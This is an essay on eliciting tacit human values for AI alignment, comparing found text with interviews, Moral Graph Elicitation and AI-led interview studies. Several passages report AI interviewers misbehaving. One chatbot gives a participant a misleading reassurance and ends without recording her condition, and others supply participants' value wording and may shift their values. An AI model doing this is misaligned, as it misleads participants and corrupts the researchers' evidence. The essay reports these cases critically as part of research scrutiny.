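# Learning human values from interviews, experience sampling, video, ethnography and deliberation as well as from text

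## What do written records leave out about human values, and what would count as capturing it?

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with what people care about. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of the evidence of what people care about is writing. Developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of books, web pages and forum posts. Such writing is *found text*, which people wrote for their own purposes and developers gathered afterwards. Many developers then adjust the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers the annotators prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

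Found text, from sermons and court judgments to advice columns, contains a great deal about values. But it tends to leave out *tacit values*, which people care about and act on but do not, or cannot readily, state. Psychologists, anthropologists and political scientists also use *elicitation*, which means producing new evidence of what people value by asking, prompting, watching or convening them. They interview people at length, or prompt them several times a day to report what they are doing or feeling (experience sampling). They record video, movement and bodily signals. They also live alongside people for months or years (ethnography) and bring them together to talk an issue through (deliberation). How much any of these methods can add depends on why a value is missing from found text.

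### Reporting bias

The best-known cause is *reporting bias*, people's tendency to write about the unusual and leave out the ordinary, so that how often something appears in text doesn't match how often it happens. The term goes back to *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), which counted everyday phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about fifteen to one that nobody would take as the real ratio of lateness to punctuality. In the same counts, "murdered" was more than four times as common as "hugged".

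Gordon and Van Durme traced the distortion partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Writers also want to be interesting. For both reasons, they leave out what the reader already expects.

The effect is less simple for values than for facts. Gordon and Van Durme also proposed that people report more on what they value, even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but rarely the number of chipmunks killed. So there is no reason to expect found text to be short of values that people argue about, celebrate or mourn. Text also conveys expected things through presupposition. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" has conveyed that people normally have two legs, and a complaint that a colleague was late conveys that colleagues ought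 to be on time. If people write about lateness more than punctuality, that is a fairly good sign that they mind lateness, though a poor guide to how often it happens. A reader cannot easily learn from this imbalance how late is too late for a funeral or a party, who may keep whom waiting, or how much anyone really cares.

A language model may also learn things that few people state outright. Writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and an early model, RoBERTa, ranked green as the usual colour of a banana. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models make the same mistake, comparing their answers about the typical colour of 521 objects with people's judgments. Picking the colour that most often preceded the object's name in Google's book collection gave the right answer 36.3% of the time, and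 small models did about as well. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and five worked examples, reached 64.9%. On objects with only one typical colour, such as carrots, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3%, against 43.9% for the word counts. Something similar holds for morals. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported a "moral direction" inside models trained on text, a scale from what one should do to what one should not, which correlated well with people's opinions in two user studies.

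The bias does not always disappear with size. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes models that correctly treat impossible events as improbable, since people rarely write about them, but have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also notes that people who depend on language to learn about a topic inherit the same gap. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the limited colour information in what sighted people say.

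These results show that a value missing from text is not necessarily missing from the model. Elicitation is still useful, because Liu and colleagues could score the models' answers only against judgments that other researchers had already collected from people. For a tacit value, no such judgments exist until somebody elicits them. New evidence therefore helps to check a model even when the model has already learned the value.

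### Four reasons for absence

Reporting bias accounts for only some of the gaps. In an online discussion, *What new psychology research could best promote AI safety*, the psychology professor Geoffrey Miller wrote more broadly that some of our most important values are hard to articulate, some are too obvious for people to discuss much, and some are embodied in our physical make-up. Miller's essay *EA's brain-over-body bias and the embodied value problem* (2022) extends the last claim to the body's regulation of things like blood sugar. Miller was replying to a researcher who planned experiments on collective feedback to AI systems, and thought the problem especially important when developers ask the public abstract questions, as in OpenAI's idea of convening citizens' assemblies. These categories suggest where to look for missing values, but Miller did not estimate how much falls into each,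 so the size of the gap remains unclear. They also leave out values that people could state but have no safe or practical way to publish. Adding those, and separating what people cannot say from what they have not noticed, gives four reasons why a value may be missing from text.

Written records may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention. Parents reviewing a nursery write about the food, the fees and the parking, but not about wanting their children to come home alive. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins calls this *relational* tacit knowledge, meaning things people could describe if someone made the effort. In a later reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason", because the knower may just not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins had studied scientists learning to build a new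 kind of laser, and much of what they had to learn from one another in person was of this kind. People can put such knowledge into words fairly easily, a bit at a time, when asked the right question.

Other values are hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the standard treatment, Michael Polanyi observed that cyclists know how to stay upright but cannot explain how. People also recognise a face, or the mood in it, without being able to say how. British police of the time used a file of 550 facial features to build a likeness from a witness's memory, and the result was still only one clue among others. Collins calls bodily abilities that people cannot explain *somatic* tacit knowledge. A nurse who can tell when a frightened patient wants a hand on the arm, and when the patient would hate it, is acting on a value but would probably struggle to write down the rule.

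A value can also go unnoticed until something disturbs it. Polanyi distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else, as a batsman relies on the bat while watching the ball. In one experiment Polanyi cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned. They could easily have described the right syllables if they had known which ones they were. Much of social life works this way. Passengers in a quiet train carriage seldom think about how loudly they are talking until somebody takes a call on speakerphone. Such knowledge often belongs to a group more than to any one person, and Collins calls it *collective* tacit knowledge. Collins notes that a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with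 a baseball bat, but it would not be a "right" move, and the group sets the criteria for what is right. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out the collective kind.

The last reason values go unrecorded is that the people who hold them write little or cannot speak freely. They may lack time, literacy, an internet connection or a widely written language, or they may fear an employer, their family or a government. Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, and the label fits here because the obstacle lies in relations between people rather than in the value itself. There is some evidence that these omissions matter for AI. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers asked members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States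 what rules an AI system should follow. The participants' rules differed from those developers had written.

One value can be missing for several of these reasons at once. A good host's sense of when guests would like to leave is partly bodily skill, partly local custom, and partly something the host never thought worth saying. Collins stresses that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and look alike to anyone who lacks them. A method can therefore bring out only the easy part of what a person leaves unsaid, yet seem to have brought out all of it.

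### Preference, norm and value

A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee or one answer over another. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people should act in some setting. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) notes that every human society has implicit rules of behaviour, and that these may lack a rational justification. Definitions of *value* vary more. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as beliefs, closely linked to emotion, that guide the choice of actions, while the anthropologist David Graeber described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. On both accounts, a value is something a person considers worth caring about, which gives them a reason to prefer one thing to another and to keep or break a norm.

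The differences between preferences, norms and values matter as soon as circumstances change. Suppose a visitor takes off her shoes at a friend's door. She prefers shoes off to shoes on, and the house has a norm about it. Her value might be respect for her host, cleanliness, or blending in. If there is now broken glass in the hall, her recorded preference is no guide, because what she does next and how she feels about it depend on her value. Li adds that preferences may rest on bad information, or may have narrowed to fit what a person's circumstances allow. Pooling preferences loses still more information. Nurses may learn to put holistic care and advocacy for the patient first, while physicians may learn to prioritize diagnosis and treatment. Averaging over both groups would hide this difference as well as the ethical principles that the two professions share.

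Alignment researchers have mostly worked with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) audited 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. About 91% did not say which group's values they meant. Only about 3% gave a "thick" account, which places a value in the social life of the people who hold it, while 66% gave a "thin" one.

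Smart and colleagues audited papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, all about learning from human feedback or building a helpful, harmless assistant. Papers that cite these works would tend to use preferences, so the 82% describes one influential tradition rather than all alignment research, and it misses the last two years. Some of the categories were also hard to apply. Two readers of the same paper agreed on thin versus thick only 52.8% of the time, and on whether it defined value at all 75.1% of the time. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but its question-by-question figures average nearer 70%. The 3% figure is best read as "very few". The finding about measurability is firmer, with 88.8% agreement. It is also more troubling, because most of these researchers took values to be measurable without having said what they were measuring.

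### Newly produced evidence

Interviews, experience sampling, video, ethnography and deliberation differ from existing text because someone collects new evidence, choosing the setting and the people. A researcher can ask about things nobody would volunteer, be present when a norm breaks down, or seek out people who do not post online. Video and bodily signals also partly capture what words leave out, but interviews and deliberation still produce words, and in practice experience sampling and ethnography mostly reach other people as typed answers and field notes.

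An experiment with photographs shows how much difference this can make. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied captions of the kind used to train models that handle both images and text. People who caption a picture rarely say where things stand in relation to each other, what happened just before, or what is absent. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion images described a spatial relation in a usable way. Adding captions translated from other languages did not improve a model's performance on these matters, which suggests that people everywhere leave out much the same things. The researchers then gave paid annotators 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard dataset's instructions, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned time. When the instructions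 asked for these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44.

The annotators saw the same pictures and spoke the same language in both conditions. They left the information out because the task did not call for it. The experiment concerns reasoning about pictures, not values, and the models tested alongside it, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. But the finding about people does not depend on the models. It applies most directly to values that are too obvious to mention, which an explicit question can bring out.

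Asking people questions helps less with the other kinds of omission, as the feedback stage of training already shows. Annotation also collects new evidence from selected people, but Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that it misses *situated* values, meaning values as they take shape for a particular person in particular circumstances. They describe three ways these values vary. People interpret the same value differently, so one group hears hate speech where another hears political frustration. How to live up to a value also depends on the setting. Fairness to the worst-off may call for a bank to wrongly approve fewer loans, because bad debt does lasting harm, and for a hospital to miss fewer diagnoses. Finally, how much one value weighs against another, such as free speech against protection from abuse, varies with culture, place and time.

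An annotator who picks the better of two answers, usually without knowing who will read the answer or why, records none of this. Arzberger and colleagues add that people often need guided reflection, deliberation or special interview techniques to become aware of such values at all. Their paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Its milder claim, that a bare comparison discards the circumstances and reasons, is hard to dispute. Its stronger claim, that a value's concrete meaning cannot be fixed before the situation arises, would also be an objection to any method that collects values today for a model to apply tomorrow.

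Tests of models have been similarly narrow. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that earlier studies either asked models about their values directly or gave them high-stakes scenarios, and it identifies none that examined the values implicit in ordinary, low-stakes tasks. One would expect such tasks to reveal most of what people take for granted.

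### Four tests for a method

Four tests allow a fair comparison between methods as different as a heart-rate monitor and a citizens' assembly.

*Reach* is the range of tacit values that a method can detect and found text misses, judged against the four reasons for absence. It can be limited to what the method explicitly asks for. When Kamath and colleagues compared instructions for writing captions, asking for numbers and positions produced more of both, but hardly anything about time. Requiring longer captions produced more of what people already tended to mention. The researchers knew from linguistic theory which missing information to ask for, but nobody has a comparable guide to values that people have not noticed.

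Evidence is *valid* if it reflects what people care about when no one is studying them. Polanyi observed that attending to the parts of a skill can spoil the performance, and that a word repeated twenty times loses its meaning. Someone who struggles to put a value into words may likewise change it, or partly invent it on the spot. The test for having captured a value also depends on why it was missing from written records.

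| Why the value is missing from text | What a method has to supply | What would suggest it has captured the value |
|---|---|---|
| Too obvious to mention | A reason to state it | People agree at once, and are puzzled that anyone asked |
| Hard to put into words | A way to show it, or help in finding words | Their choices are consistent across cases even where their explanations fail |
| Unnoticed until disturbed | A disturbance, a contrast or an outsider's eye | They recognise it afterwards and can point to earlier occasions when they acted on it |
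| Holders write little or cannot speak freely | Access, safety and trust | It recurs among such people when they feel safe, and is rare in the written record |

None of these signs is conclusive. People agree with flattering descriptions of themselves, and consistent choices can come from habit or fear. A method deserves more confidence when two different kinds of signs support the same conclusion.

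*Cost* includes money, researchers' time, and the effort and privacy that participants give up. It quickly limits scale. Kamath and colleagues paid their annotators 15 dollars an hour, which came to a modest sum for 100 pictures, but they could not afford to produce a full training set the same way.

*New bias* is the error a method introduces. Researchers' choices of people, setting and questions shape the result, and volunteers may be unusual or may behave differently because someone is watching. Arzberger and colleagues warn of the same problem in annotation, where a model can be trained to treat the views of a few paid workers, or of whoever wrote their guidelines, as what everyone wants. These biases should be compared with those of found text, which are also large. New evidence from a small, skewed sample can still be useful if its errors are of a different kind, because researchers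 can then look more closely where it differs from the written record.

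## How can an interview bring out values a person has never put into words?

When asked directly what they value, most people answer with a word such as "honesty" or "family", or with a rule or a slogan. These answers may be sincere, but found text already contains plenty of them. Interviewers who want to learn more usually start from a choice the person has made. People can often describe what they did and noticed even when they have never worked out why it mattered to them.

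### Starting from a choice

Suppose a woman has moved her father out of a care home. If an interviewer asks why, she may say she values dignity. If the interviewer asks about the day she decided, she may remember that two carers talked over her father's head while they dressed him, and that he no longer picked his own shirt. These details show what she means by dignity, and she may never have connected them before. A question about one occasion also gives her less room to theorise about herself than a question about what she usually does.

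The most systematic version of this approach is the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, largely with fire commanders. Its purpose is to find out what experts know but don't say. The expert picks a difficult incident and tells the story from start to finish. The interviewer then goes back over it to build a timeline and find the moments when the expert could have acted differently. For each moment, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what they were trying to achieve, and what a beginner would have missed. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant ordered a crew out of a burning house just before the floor gave way, and attributed the decision to a sixth sense. The main fire was in the basement, and questioning brought out that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

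*Laddering* means asking repeatedly why something matters. It began in clinical psychology in the 1960s, and market researchers use it to connect the features of a product with what buyers want from life. A father who chose a school because it is nearby might, when asked why that matters, say that his daughter can walk home alone. Asked again, he might say that she will learn to manage without him, and then that he wants her to be free. The early answers are usually the most informative, because nearly everybody eventually names freedom, security or happiness. Asking why also encourages people to give reasons that sound respectable, whether or not those reasons affected the choice.

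Laddering leads from a particular choice towards general aims, while questions about what a person noticed lead back to particulars. Either method can produce a story that is plausible but untrue. The fire in the basement confirmed that the lieutenant's clues had been real, but an interviewer has nothing comparable to inspect when a person describes a value.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) turned questions of this kind into an AI alignment procedure called *Moral Graph Elicitation*. A language model interviews participants about what matters in a given situation, and the participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser.

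A value here is a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely instrumental, a definition that comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend looks for a place that is open and allows for intimacy. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what the person cares about in friendship.

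The process starts with a question a chatbot might receive that is hard to answer well. In the trial, participants could choose a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

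The chatbot had instructions for getting past slogans. It usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when making a choice guided by the value. If the participant answered with a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect, which is a short form of laddering. If the participant got stuck, it could ask for a story from their own life, much as interviewers do in the critical decision method. If that didn't work, it could ask about someone they admire and what that person would notice.

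Klingefjord and colleagues call the answers *attentional policies*, meaning the things a person attends to when making a choice. The chatbot then filters out policies that are merely instrumental, leaving those the person sees as worth attending to for their own sake, as part of living well. Another prompt turns these into a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

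The paper illustrates the format with three cards that could all be called honesty. Someone with the "Epistemic Humility" card attends to doubts about the evidence, while someone with the "Honest Exchange" card attends to how the other person might misread their words. The third card, "Embodied Authenticity", is about speaking and acting in ways that feel true to oneself, even when that is hard. Its holder attends to sensations of openness or constriction, and to moments when words "resonate in my body" or clash with an inner sense of truth. They also attend to chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky, and to feeling settled when their words and actions match.

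This is a good example of what a card can do for a value that is hard to put into words. A reader can learn from it where to look and how this person's honesty differs from the other two kinds, but not what the constriction feels like or how strong it has to be before the person speaks up. Somebody who knows the feeling could probably use the card straight away, but it is less clear how a chatbot should use it. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a human in the same situation.

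Many participants produce similar cards, so software compares each new card with the existing ones. If it finds a match, the participant sees the existing card in place of their own and says how well it fits.

The last stage links the cards into a *moral graph*. GPT-4 writes short stories about a made-up person who used to live by one value and now lives by another. In one story, the narrator sticks to routines for the sake of discipline and ends up exhausted. After talking with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spends hours happily reading and decides that curiosity is the better guide. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority agrees,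 the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.

Formally, the graph is a tuple (S, C, U, V, E) of scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges, where the edges are the arrows. The process takes scenarios and users as input and produces contexts, values and edges. To find the leading values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. If some participants consider value A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, D gets credit for both judgments, whereas a simple vote count would credit D only for the second.

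Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people, recruited to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair.

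The researchers used a language model to search the chats about abortion and found 60 in which the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The value that came up most often in these chats, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, although nobody had told the software whose experience was relevant. It slipped slightly when values were ranked by direct votes instead. This is one value from one scenario, but it suggests that the method might pick up things people learn by living through a situation and recognise when someone else points them out.

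### Does approval mean that a card is accurate?

One of Klingefjord and colleagues' aims was political and required high approval, because people are unlikely to accept an AI system's values if they cannot recognise their own among them. But approval is weak evidence that a card is accurate. In a classroom demonstration in 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile, which each believed was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

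Something similar may have happened in the trial. After the software merged similar cards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well. They may have shared the value, as the researchers conclude, or cards in this warm and fairly general style may suit almost anyone.

Another result is just as hard to interpret. Participants chose which cards from a selection seemed wise for their scenario. They chose cards from other scenarios almost exactly as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but the rates would also match if the cards were too vague to belong to any particular situation. Participants did turn down more than 60% of the cards, so they were not agreeing with everything. A simple check would be to mix each person's card with several others and see whether they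 could pick it out.

The fairness figure also covers only participants' views of where their own card ended up, not of the whole graph. Participants saw their card next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether its position was fair. The graph has only one cycle, but 100 arrows among 85 values, divided between contexts, leave few places where votes could contradict each other.

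The votes may partly reflect GPT-4's storytelling, because it was told to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. Researchers could also write every story in both directions and see whether the votes reverse.

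The one interview the paper prints in full shows how approval can hide a poor fit. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision of her own, she gave an answer that few opinion polls would have reached. She recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, and said she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

The chatbot then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that helping Muslims or Buddhists follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked again. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding that condition. Its reassurance was also misleading, because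 the graph is meant to combine many people's values into one guide for a model.

People's approval of the values inferred about them would be more informative if they were questioned in more detail. The participants in *AI and My Values* (2026) chatted casually with a chatbot and then spent 90 minutes with a researcher going through what a model had inferred about their values. They began with a graph that connected the topics they had talked about with areas of life such as work, culture and leisure. People can object to one link in a graph more easily than to a well-written summary.

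A stricter test is to predict something the participant has not yet said, as researchers have done with simulations based on interviews with 1,052 people. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a small test of this kind about privacy. Participants played a role-playing game, and a language model used the record of their play to predict how they would answer ten yes-or-no questions a few days later, such as whether they would scan a QR code to redeem a discount. Ten such questions make a rough test, since guessing gets about half of them right, but they check whether the model's description predicts participants' answers instead of whether participants like it. Researchers could test values cards the same way. The 2024 trial, which still seems to be the main evidence for the cards, did not include such a test.

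### Interviewing 80,508 people

A good interview used to require a trained person's full attention, which kept most studies small. A language model can interview thousands of people at once. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has done this on the largest scale so far, using a version of Claude called Anthropic Interviewer. The tool first drafts an interview plan based on the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit the plan. It then talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, it helps the researchers analyse the transcripts.

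Anthropic (2025) first tested the tool on 1,250 professionals, asking how they use AI at work. One microbiologist described working with a strain of bacteria where the next step had to begin when the cells reached a particular colour. The microbiologist said that the differences in colour "have to be seen to be understood" and that instructions are seldom written down. The interview revealed that this knowledge exists and why text lacks it, but did not convey what the colours look like.

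The main study followed in December 2025. Anthropic invited Claude users to take part, and within a week 80,508 people did, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the main questions. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It then asked about the hope behind the answer and what fulfilling that hope would make possible. Next it asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to it or to "what you value".

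The question about underlying hopes is a single step of laddering, and it changed some people's answers. Many began with productivity and moved on to life outside work. A wish to automate emails, for example, turned out to be a wish for more time with family. One office worker in Colombia was pleased that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. In the final count, 18.8% of people mainly wanted to do better work, 13.7% personal growth or wellbeing, 13.5% help managing their lives and 11.1% free time.

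People constantly write about wanting more time with their families, so this is far from a value that nobody had ever put into words. The follow-up question was still useful because it connected that wish to a request about email, a link that a developer could easily miss by looking at the request alone. One participant wrote in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, that the results were "about what you'd expect".

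Claude also sorted the answers. It assigned each person a single main hope but as many concerns as they mentioned, 2.3 on average. Claude has to put someone who first talks about email and later about family into one category, and its choice depends on how much weight it gives to the follow-up. Since Claude asked the questions, classified the replies and picked out representative quotations, any blind spot it has could affect every stage.

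The sample is very large, but everyone in it used Claude and chose to answer. About 23,000 lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with roughly 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The study therefore missed people who avoid AI or have no access to it, including many of those whose values appear least in found text, and recruiting more people the same way would not fix this.

Anthropic acknowledges that its participants already found AI useful, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have encouraged optimism and led people to describe tensions between their hopes and concerns. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic replies that if the order of questions had produced such pairings, they should be about equally strong for every topic, whereas the ratio ranged from 1.6 to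 3. This is a reasonable argument that the order isn't the whole explanation. But the order could still affect some topics more than others, and Anthropic's reply does not cover the generally positive tone of the answers.

### AI and human interviewers compared

To find out what an AI interviewer gains or loses, researchers need AI and human interviewers to give the same interview to similar people. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI interview?* with university students in Denmark, who answered questions about times when they had needed help with their studies. They randomly assigned the students to an AI interviewer or to one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. Everyone used the same text chat, and the students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

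| | AI-led (20 interviews) | Human-led (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Average time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
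| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text, mainly because it typed faster. These differences also partly reflect the researchers' settings, since seven of the AI interviews reached the limit of 44 questions. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, but after correction for multiple comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

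For values, the specificity score matters most, because it measures whether people described concrete experiences instead of generalities. Guven and colleagues found no clear difference in specificity between human and AI interviewers, but their estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36 on a five-point scale, where a loss of half a point would be substantial. Both kinds of interviewer also had trouble getting students to describe their experiences in depth. The study shows that a cheap AI interviewer can keep people on topic and talking, but not that it can match a skilled human at drawing out what somebody has never said.

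The comparison put both the AI and the human interviewers at a disadvantage. The AI was a small model, with about seven billion parameters, and far weaker than current systems. On the first day it repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages of irrelevant text. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from that day and revised the system. The human interviewers had to type, and could not use tone of voice or a friendly introduction to build trust. Guven and colleagues conclude that expert interviewers are still the better choice wherever a project can afford them.

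Asking more questions does not guarantee better follow-up. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified all 428 turns taken by a voice interviewer, based on a 2025 version of GPT-4o, in conversations with 15 participants. The bot used only 21 turns (4.9%) to ask for an example or more detail about something the person had just said, and far more to acknowledge answers. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with a question included more than one, and participants often answered only the first.

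Zhang and colleagues had no human-led interview on the same topic to compare these percentages with, and they describe them as a snapshot of one model. Still, the critical decision method uses detailed follow-up to get past a person's first answer, and this interviewer did very little of that without specific instructions. Participants felt less social pressure with the bot, but they also elaborated less.

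### Leading questions and borrowed words

Every interviewer can influence the answers. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents another AI interviewer, defines a leading question as one that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response". *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation for testing AI interviewers, has a language model check each of the interviewer's turns for leading questions and, separately, for supportive remarks such as encouragement and empathy. But one remark can be both leading and supportive. An interviewer who says "That's a compelling vision" encourages the person to go on, and also tells them which kind of answer is welcome.

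People may want to please an interviewer even when it is a machine, particularly if they know who built it. In Anthropic's pilot, 97% of the professionals felt the conversation captured their thoughts well. Yet 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaboration and 35% as doing tasks for them, while a separate analysis of Claude conversations found 47% collaboration and 49% automation. The first pair of figures counts people, the second counts tasks, and the samples differ, so the gap does not prove that anyone misdescribed their own work. Anthropic lists wishful self-description and a desire to look good among the possible explanations. The skipped questions in Guven and colleagues' study hint that a machine may be easier to refuse than a person. If so, people may feel less need to please it or to make an effort.

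An AI interviewer can also supply the words it is supposed to draw out of the participant. An anonymous participant in Anthropic's large study posted what appears to be their conversation online as *Interview with Claude* (2025). They wanted an assistant that would keep track of appointments, send reminders and buy groceries. Claude replied that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" and asked whether that sounded right. The participant said "Yeah", then talked about having ADHD and wanting "genuine help, no distractions". A researcher who coded this exchange by its clearest statement of a goal would be coding Claude's sentence, although the participant's own words are less tidy and point to something a little different. Later, when Claude asked how they reconciled their hopes for AI with the harm it was doing to their career in visual effects, the participant rejected the suggestion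 that they had, and said they didn't try to.

The chatbot in Klingefjord and colleagues' printed interview did much the same. The participant had said only that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. The chatbot told her that part of what she valued was "the process of maturation and reflection".

An interview may change the values it is meant to record. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice about a dilemma and completed a questionnaire about their values. Some then discussed a second dilemma with a language model in no more than five messages. Everyone then completed the questionnaire again. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports longer-lasting effects from conversations in Chinese about acts such as a manager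 promoting an undeserving relative. Neither experiment tested research interviews, and an interviewer that only asks questions may have less influence. But the chatbots in Anthropic's study and the moral graph trial did more than ask questions, and a typical interview is longer than five messages.

Developers have responded mainly by limiting what the model may do. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform behind the student interviews. Researchers write the main questions and can require the system to ask them word for word. The model writes only the follow-ups, guided by examples, and separate checks make it move on when someone has refused to answer or has said enough. Researchers can also rehearse the interview with simulated respondents. Gårdhus and colleagues accept that the model may still steer a conversation off course, and that the field has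 no agreed way to measure how well such interviews work.

Fixed questions make interviews easier to compare, but interviewers still improvise the follow-ups, where they can both discover unstated values and lead people toward particular answers. Banning new content from the follow-ups would be too strict, because a person who cannot find words for a value may need the interviewer to suggest some, as human interviewers have long done.

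A better precaution might be for the interviewer to suggest two or three different wordings, including one that is probably wrong, and to record who suggested which words. The interviewer can then ask the person for another occasion when the value made a difference. Someone who only agreed with a well-phrased suggestion will probably struggle to think of one.

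## Do people's accounts of their values match what they do?

Someone who can recall several occasions when a value guided them has a consistent account of themselves, but the account may still be wrong. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often don't know why they choose as they do, and that they make up plausible reasons without realising it. If so, even a skilled interviewer could record a detailed and sincere description of values that didn't influence what the person did.

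### Invented reasons

The classic case for this view is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by at a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

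Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would be a plausible reason for a choice of that kind, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that supports this, women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have.

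The outsiders' guesses closely matched the readers' own explanations. For ratings of intelligence, both were accurate, correlating with the true effects at 0.94 for readers and 0.98 for outsiders. For how much readers liked the applicant, and how sympathetic or flexible they thought she was, their explanations were only weakly or negatively correlated with the true effects (−0.31 to 0.14). People seem to explain themselves accurately when their culture has a clear rule about what ought to count, as it does for intelligence.

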